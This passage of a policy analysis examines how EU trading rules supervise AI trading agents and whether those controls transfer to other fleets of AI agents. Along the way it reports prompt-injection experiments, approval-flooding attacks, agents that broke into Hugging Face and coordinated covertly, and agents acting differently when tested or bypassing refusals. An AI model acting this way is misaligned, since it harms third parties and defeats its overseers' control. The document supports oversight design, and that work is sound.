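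A firm can partly address the problem by defining normal trading as what the agent is allowed to do. It could list the permitted instruments, the usual range of positions and the fastest acceptable pace of selling, and raise an alert whenever the agent goes outside these limits. This satisfies the wording of Article 16 fairly well, but it would miss a bad decision made within the limits.

AI makes it harder to meet the rule that compliance staff have a general understanding of the algorithms. ESMA infers from this rule that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, but it doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. ESMA also wants national regulators to check how firms take AI into account in their yearly self-assessments. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, advises firms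 to address AI specifically in those assessments.

An agent can write a reason for every trade, but that reason may not be why it made the trade. If an agent says it sold because of a headline, staff could rerun the decision several times without the headline. If the agent still sells each time, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. These checks are too slow for a fast market, but staff could run them before deployment to judge how far to trust the agent's explanations.

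### Breeden on human approval and market-wide kill switches

Breeden considers having a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" and says more sophisticated governance may be needed. Going without human approval would change little for algorithmic trading, where nobody approves child orders now. It matters more for retail accounts, where a person has usually confirmed each trade, though a customer whose agent proposes three trades a week can still check them all.

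Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a topic for research and did not propose a rule.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would have to identify them, but the codes on EU orders distinguish algorithms from people, not language models from other algorithms. It would also stop the agents that were buying. A switch that stopped everyone would be much like the halts that exchanges already have, which may not be enough. In Wang and Saxena's fake-headline simulations, the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs.

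### Do trading agents herd?

Breeden said that the Bank of England was working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on simulations of herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the plan to compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones built on language models, and to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026, and the description includes no results.

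In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that was not explained by the gap between the share's price and its fair value. These unexplained parts matched more closely between models that scored higher on general tests. Whether two models came from the same vendor made no significant difference. The analysis compared 21 pairs, but they all come from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

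The similarity matters because it limits how far one model's mistakes cancel out another's. If the unexplained part of each model's trading has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, then the variance of the average across *N* models is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. With 100 models, the variance would fall only to about 0.0101, roughly the same as with two fully independent models. Agents that share the same model are presumably even more alike. Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that connect agents allow Anthropic's Claude.

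Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to fair value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions hidden in market commentary, which is also a risk for trading firms.

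When planning for failures, a firm should count agents that share a model or a news feed as one group. If the risk function uses AI to review alerts, it may also need a different model, because a second copy of the trading model could treat the same false story as true.

### The AI Act's version of human oversight

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets detailed duties for those it classes as high-risk. Trading is not currently on the high-risk list, although ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review. An agent that deals directly with people may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

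In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti argues that trading belongs in the EU AI Act's high-risk group, and finds the Act more detailed than Article 17(2) of MiFID II on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight. However, much of the detail in EU trading law is in RTS 6, and a comparison with RTS 6 is less one-sided.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
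| Who has the main duty | The provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it | The firm that trades |
| Who oversees | People in no fixed role | The trader in charge and an independent risk function |
| Understanding | Overseers must be able to grasp the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output | Staff need enough technical knowledge, and compliance staff a general understanding |
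| Relying too much on the system | Overseers must be able to stay aware of this tendency | No mention |
| Speed | No deadline | Alert within five seconds, action as soon as possible |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state | Immediate cancellation of orders, and plans for an orderly shutdown |

The AI Act is stronger than RTS 6 on what overseers must understand, which is where RTS 6 fits AI agents least well. It also mentions over-reliance, which would be useful to add to RTS 6 because people tend to trust software too much when it is usually right. RTS 6 is much stronger on speed and on who must be watching.

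There are good reasons not to apply the whole Act to trading. Azzutti proposes ranking financial AI by its methods, capability and how much depends on it, but acknowledges that regulators would have to define and rank each use without legal ambiguity. That would be difficult because the same language model can both summarise research and place orders.

The focus on providers also fits poorly, because a vendor of a general-purpose model may not know that a client trades with it. A partly hedged trading strategy has no obvious safe state in which to halt. RTS 6 could instead require firms to understand their AI systems and guard against over-relying on them, which would probably achieve most of the benefit with less overlap.

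### Oversight in four layers

Kurshan and colleagues propose a larger change. They argue that financial firms' usual way of managing models, with one validation at the start and periodic reviews afterwards, fails for systems that keep learning. Their alternative has four layers:

- **Beside each model,** a module checks its inputs and behaviour, and can slow or isolate it within milliseconds.
- **Across the firm,** software combines data from these modules with information such as position limits, so that staff can see faults that affect many models at once.
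- **At the regulator,** agents look for dangerous patterns in anonymised data from many firms.
- **At independent auditors,** further modules check that the other layers work.

One layer of monitoring might not be enough to detect sham orders. If one agent places large sham sell orders and a second agent at the same firm buys while the price is low, a module monitoring either agent would capture only half of the scheme. The firm-wide layer could connect the two halves, but if the agents belonged to different firms, only the regulator's layer could connect them.

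The first two layers resemble the pre-trade controls and independent monitoring that RTS 6 already requires. The regulator's layer is the most original, and it addresses herding, which no single firm can observe. Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with earlier simulations of individual components, in which a program trained to detect sham orders eventually forced the trading program to trade honestly. This result is encouraging, but they don't test the whole system, so it doesn't show that the four layers would work together at a bank.

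The design also wouldn't replace the people who must monitor trading under Article 16. Firms might resist sending regulators a constant stream of data about their models, as they resisted giving the CFTC access to their source code. Anonymised data would reveal less, however.

A more serious difficulty is that regulators could send a faulty compulsory update to the controls at many firms and stop hundreds of agents at once. They would have to test each update and release it to a few firms first, as careful trading firms do with new algorithms.

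## Whether trading supervision can serve as a model for other fleets of AI agents

Companies also run AI agents that answer customers, write software and buy supplies. A large fleet takes far more actions than staff could approve one by one. Trading firms have had this problem with their programs for years, and several writers have proposed trading supervision as a model for other agents.

### The argument

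The argument has three premises:

1. In trading, a few people answer for a very large number of automated actors, at a tolerable cost.
2. This works because of what an order is like. It passes through a gate, has a price and a size, and carries an identity. The firm can cancel it until it trades, and exchanges and clearing members check it too.
3. Other fleets of agents have these features, or their owners can add them.

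If all three hold, duties like those in RTS 6 and the market access rule should work for other fleets.

In 2017, Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan suggested that trading agents could serve as a case study for regulating autonomous agents in general, according to *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge's introduction to the journal issue that included the paper. Wellman hoped that experience with near-term agents would provide lessons for much more advanced AI, as Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016). In his slides for a talk, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016), he named speed, autonomy and scalability as what is special about trading algorithms, though an agent that sends email has these features too.

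Later writers have borrowed particular controls from trading. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) cites trading firms as evidence that oversight has to work at several levels, from a firm's own limits to exchange halts and regulation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets for AI agents with circuit breakers, identifiers tied to legal owners and perhaps a tiny tax on each interaction. The tax idea comes from proposals to curb high-frequency trading. In an interview with Lawfare, Jonathan Zittrain discussed the flash crash alongside the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread across the internet further than its author intended.

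In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the essayist meelod starts from Knight Capital and argues that an agent's access to tools should be a privilege with hard limits, as market access is. But meelod treats finance as a source of good questions, not a template. Boddington and colleagues were also cautious about generalising. They wrote that anyone drawing wider conclusions would have to consider the underlying ethical framework, and noted that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system as given.

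### Is the cost tolerable?

Judging by the headcounts of firms such as Virtu and XTX, it is fairly safe to say that few people answer for many programs. It is harder to show that the cost is tolerable. Knight, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs together lost at least $540 million in their best-known errors. That is small compared with the $250 billion that XTX alone trades in a day, but it excludes other investors' losses and the total cost of supervision.

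Trading firms also have an unusually strong reason to supervise well, because a runaway program usually loses its owner's money first. Boddington and colleagues cite this fear of loss as an incentive to address the problem. A company whose agents issue refunds has the same incentive.

A company's financial incentive to monitor its agents is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassing customers. The company's figures improve, so nobody inside has a financial reason to look closely.

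One way to make owners pay for harm their AI agents cause is to require a bond. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should have to post one before it takes on high-consequence tasks, and forfeit it to the injured party if an independent check finds negligence or malice. That could work, but setting the size of the bond requires estimating how much harm the agent could do.

### No common unit of risk

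In trading, that estimate is easy to start. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends checking every new or modified order against a maximum size. This check doesn't depend on why a program sent the order. Multiplying an order's price by its size gives its value in money, which a firm can add up across thousands of orders.

Emails, code changes and purchases have no such unit in common. A company can cap an agent at 200 emails a day, but 200 delivery notices may do less harm than one message with a customer's medical records attached. The essayist meelod concedes that a position limit has a clear meaning, while its equivalent for an agent depends on the setting.

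The usual reply is to set limits on things that software can count. According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), a system outside the model can fully enforce limits on steps, external calls and elapsed time, because it checks them between actions. An agent's computing bill is harder to cap, because the exact cost of a call to the model is known only after the call ends.

*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, recommends reserving a cautious estimate of each call's cost before making the call. If an agent has $4 left and its next call could cost up to $6, the system refuses the call, even though it might have cost only $1. It also recommends one cap at the model provider and another for each agent. Futures markets similarly have limits at both the trading firm and the exchange.

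There is some evidence that spending caps can limit what AI agents spend. *APEX* (2026) tested a spending policy for agents that pay for access to online services. The policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, which the paper attributes to the policy deliberately blocking requests that exceeded the budget. The test doesn't show whether an owner would have wanted those particular requests blocked.

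Trading controls can also interfere with legitimate work. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a simulator for testing controls on AI trading agents, compares what each control prevents with how much it interferes with the agent's legitimate task. For example, a cap on the total size of an agent's waiting orders is less useful if it also prevents a lot of proper trading. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes its experiment as the first to measure how an enforced budget affects the share of tasks that software agents complete.

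The larger weakness of a spending cap is that it limits what the agent costs its owner, not the damage it does. An agent could delete a customer database using less than a cent's worth of computing. A spending cap is therefore a good counterpart to a capital threshold only when an agent's main power is to spend money.

### Permission gates

Orders leave a trading firm through a limited number of connections, so the firm can put a check in front of each. An office agent may have access to email, a browser, shared files and a database, and any code it writes can use whatever the agent's account can reach. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single malicious instruction planted in an agent's input can lead it to send mass emails, delete data or misuse passwords.

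For AI agents, the nearest counterpart to a pre-trade control is a permission gate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one in which software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be reversed. The software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The forbidden list works like a hard block in trading, and the request to a person works like a soft block.

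People click through soft blocks on AI agents, as they did at Citigroup. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure proves little alone, because most commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which researchers slipped one dangerous command into the routine prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. Hyrax reports that only 143 of them, or 13.6%, caught it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions.

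Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default at the time, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them first, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

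People seem to do better when they review something larger than a single step. According to Hyrax, the same users who approve 97% of single prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans. This favours the trading model, where a person decides on the parent order and nobody approves the child orders. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step.

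But a plan doesn't constrain an agent as tightly as a parent order constrains an execution algorithm. An order for 200,000 shares gives software an exact total to enforce, while a plan to "clean up the customer records" leaves open which records to change and how. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. One practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route.

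Attackers can also exploit human approvers by flooding them with requests. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in most designs that limited the number.

Automated gates are clearly better than tired people, but they are less exact than a price collar, which stops every order outside its range when it works properly. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands lets 11 of every 100 through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated systems missed some actions the user hadn't authorised when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The equally exact control for agents is to withhold access altogether. An agent without the password to the live database can't delete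 it, however it interprets its instructions, but it can't do any useful work there either.

### Taking an action back

Many of an AI agent's actions can't be undone, and a trading firm can't cancel a completed trade either. But the firm can usually get out of an unwanted position at a price. Knight got rid of billions of dollars of unwanted shares at a cost of about 7% of their value. If an agent leaks a document, the company has no market in which to buy it back.

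Owners can make some agent actions cancellable by delaying them. If 500 agents each send six emails an hour and the mail server holds every message for ten minutes, about 500 emails are waiting at any moment, and a kill switch can delete them all. A ten-minute delay is acceptable for an invoice but makes live chat unworkable.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes rollbacks, which are mechanisms for voiding or undoing an agent's actions. These suit internal records, where the company controls every copy, but help much less once another party has acted on the mistake. If an agent wrongly cancels a supplier's contract and the supplier sells the goods elsewhere, restoring the old database entry won't bring the goods back.

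### No exchange is watching

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange noticed Knight's problem and called the firm within minutes. Exchanges also send trading firms and their clearing members drop copies, which are separate records of completed trades. These are useful only if they arrive promptly, and the Chicago Fed found that some exchanges sent them within microseconds and others only at the end of the day.

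An exchange knows from the first order which member to call, but most other fleets of AI agents have nobody in this position. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Chocron and colleagues explain that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible and ask it to step in. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

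The obvious remedy is to give agents identifiers. Chan and colleagues discuss an ID that would mark one running copy of an agent and could link it to a legally responsible person or company, and link helper agents to the agent that created them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes adding the agent's creator, deployer, owner, controller and software version. JPMorgan Chase also recommends that firms be able to attribute each agent's actions.

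Using agent IDs is fairly easy inside one company, but across the internet they work only if other parties ask for them. An exchange can reject every order that lacks a code, but an online shop can't require an agent ID from every visitor without turning away its human customers. Chan and colleagues suggest agent channels, which are separate entrances that give agents better access to a service and that the service could close during an incident. They also acknowledge that IDs could expose users' identities or help attackers choose targets.

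Chocron and colleagues tested a way to trace an agent to a customer account without an ID. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference number, in something the agent will read. The investigator then asks the model's vendor to search its logs from the few minutes around that time for the string and identify the account. When the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide, the vendor recovered every reference number planted in a conversation.

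An owner who wants to hide can rewrite everything before it reaches the model, so the researchers also planted combinations of topic, tone and style. In one setting, the vendor recovered 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. Recovery fell to 19.2% when the adversary knew the list of possible traits and rewrote the ones it found. The method is therefore promising for tracing the agents of careless owners, who matter most for this argument, and less reliable against criminals. It also can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their own computers, because no vendor has logs to search.

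Model vendors could take on part of an exchange's role, since they can suspend an account and set an outer spending cap. But a vendor sees only the calls to its model, not what the agent then does with the answers. And unlike a clearing member, it doesn't normally guarantee its customers' debts.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. From each group to the next, the deploying company can apply fewer of the controls itself. Trading belongs mostly in the second group, because every member of an exchange has accepted its rulebook. A fleet on the open internet could copy all of a trading firm's internal controls and still lack the protection that an exchange's rules provide.

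Someone could build the missing institution. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes that agents deal with each other in separated markets with controlled links to the outside. It argues that this separation may help limit the spread of a crisis, but concedes that a completely sealed market would be useless. This remains a proposal, and an agent whose job is to email the public can't do that job from inside such a market.

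### Copies that fail together

If a misleading web page has a 1% chance of fooling each agent, independently of the others, it will fool about five agents in a fleet of 500. If the agents are copies of one model and the page exploits a weakness in that model, it may fool all 500.

Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned that a future financial crisis might be traced to too many firms relying on a single model or data source. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, contrasts this with the economist Tyler Cowen's reply that the number of models will grow and trading approaches will diversify. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar trades, which is some evidence against Cowen's view. His reply also offers little reassurance about a single company, which will often find it cheaper to run one model.

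Still, shared faults are just as familiar in trading, so this is a weak objection to using trading supervision as a model, though it is a good reason to adopt the firm-wide limits along with the limits on each program.

Coordination is a more serious difference. Trading programs mostly affect each other through prices, while other agents may be able to exchange messages. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and that many had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reid and colleagues examine hidden coordination to evade monitoring, among other failures. A company that uses some agents to watch others can't assume that the watchers are independent of the agents they watch.

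Agents may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, which a conventional trading program can't do unless someone writes it that way. Good behaviour in approval tests and drills is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the details of monitoring from the agents, which may help. Limits outside the model, such as refund caps and withheld passwords, are a better answer because they work whatever the agent is trying to do.

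### Two fleets, control by control

Suppose one company has 500 agents that issue refunds, and another has 500 that edit its software.

| Duty in trading | Refund agents | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order | Cap on each refund | Forbidden files and commands, since the size of a change says little about its danger |
| Capital threshold | Cap on the whole fleet's refunds | None, since a spending cap limits only the computing bill |
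| Real-time alerts | Refunds far above or below normal | Failed tests and odd commands, though many faults stay hidden |
| Kill switch | Blocks new refunds and cancels unpaid ones | Stops the agents, but released code keeps running |
| Orderly shutdown | Staff take over the queue | Staff finish or reverse half-made changes |
| Identity on each order | Agent and operator codes on each refund | The same codes on each change |
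| Approval of new versions | Before any change to the model or refund policy | Before any change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Independent monitor | Finance or risk staff | Engineers with the authority to stop a release |
| Checks by venues and clearing members | Partly, by the company's bank or payment processor | None |

A fleet of AI agents that handles refund requests resembles a trading desk. If the agents receive 12,000 requests an hour and grant half of them at $40 each, they pay out $240,000 an hour, or $60,000 every 15 minutes. If they refer 1% of requests to people who need three minutes for each, the work would occupy six people full-time, so seven or eight on duty could probably handle it.

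Now a faulty update makes the agents grant every request, which doubles their usual payouts. Each agent normally pays out $3,840 in eight hours and has a cap of $6,000 a day. At the doubled rate, an agent takes more than six hours to reach that cap, by which time the fleet has paid out $3 million, half of it wrongly. A cap of $90,000 per quarter-hour on the whole fleet would stop the payments after about 11 minutes, with $45,000 wrongly paid.

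A spending cap would not catch agents that start refusing valid claims, because the company saves money while its customers bear the loss. The company needs an alert for unusually low refunds, and someone who will act on it even though the figures look good. Trading rules offer little help with this, because a trading program that stops trading mostly hurts its owner.

Trading supervision is much harder to apply to the software fleet. If each agent makes four changes a day, the company has 2,000 to review. At 15 minutes each, that would take 63 people working full time. Three or four people could check a random 5%, but if four changes a day were dangerous, they would see only about one of the 20 dangerous changes made every five days. More automation also adds to the load. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users of its automated gate ship about 25% more code changes.

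A limit on the size of code changes doesn't help much, since a one-line change to a password check can do more harm than 10,000 lines of new documentation. An alert within five seconds wouldn't help much either, because a change may do no harm until years later. Knight Capital's untested code change of 2005 did its damage only in 2012, so someone watching the system on the day of the change would have seen nothing wrong.

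The company has to rely on software engineering controls instead. It can run automatic tests, keep the agents away from live systems, and release each change to 1% of users first, so that a fault that shows up within an hour never reaches the other 99%. A slow data leak could pass all of these controls. For agents that propose changes to live software, meelod recommends reviewing the changes, the tests, the permissions and the conditions for release. This seems right, though little of it comes from finance.

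### Which duties transfer

The duties about people and records carry over to both fleets almost unchanged, because they don't depend on what an agent does. Any company can keep an inventory of its agents, name someone who answers for each one, approve new versions, and give an independent person the authority to stop the agents. FCA inspections found that trading firms neglected these duties more often than any others.

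Other fleets of AI agents need substitutes for trading's limits, cancellation and identification, and the quality of these substitutes varies a lot. A refund cap works as well as an order limit. Withholding permissions is just as firm but prevents more useful work, while a classifier helps but misses some of the actions it should block. A delay before sending can make an email cancellable for a few minutes. Agent IDs work within a company, but they will work between companies only if enough companies agree on a standard.

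Most fleets of AI agents have no real counterpart to an exchange where every action is visible, a clearing member with its own money at risk, or a market where a mistake can be reversed at a loss of a few per cent. Real-time monitoring also misses slow harms, such as those from a hidden software fault, because there is nothing to detect at the time.

Trading supervision is a good model for fleets whose agents mainly move money through a system the company controls, but a weak one where a single small action can do unlimited damage that nobody can measure in advance. A company can find out which kind of fleet it has by trying to estimate the most damage one agent could do to anyone in the next ten minutes. If it can't, it should restrict what the agents can reach before it decides how many of them one person can supervise.
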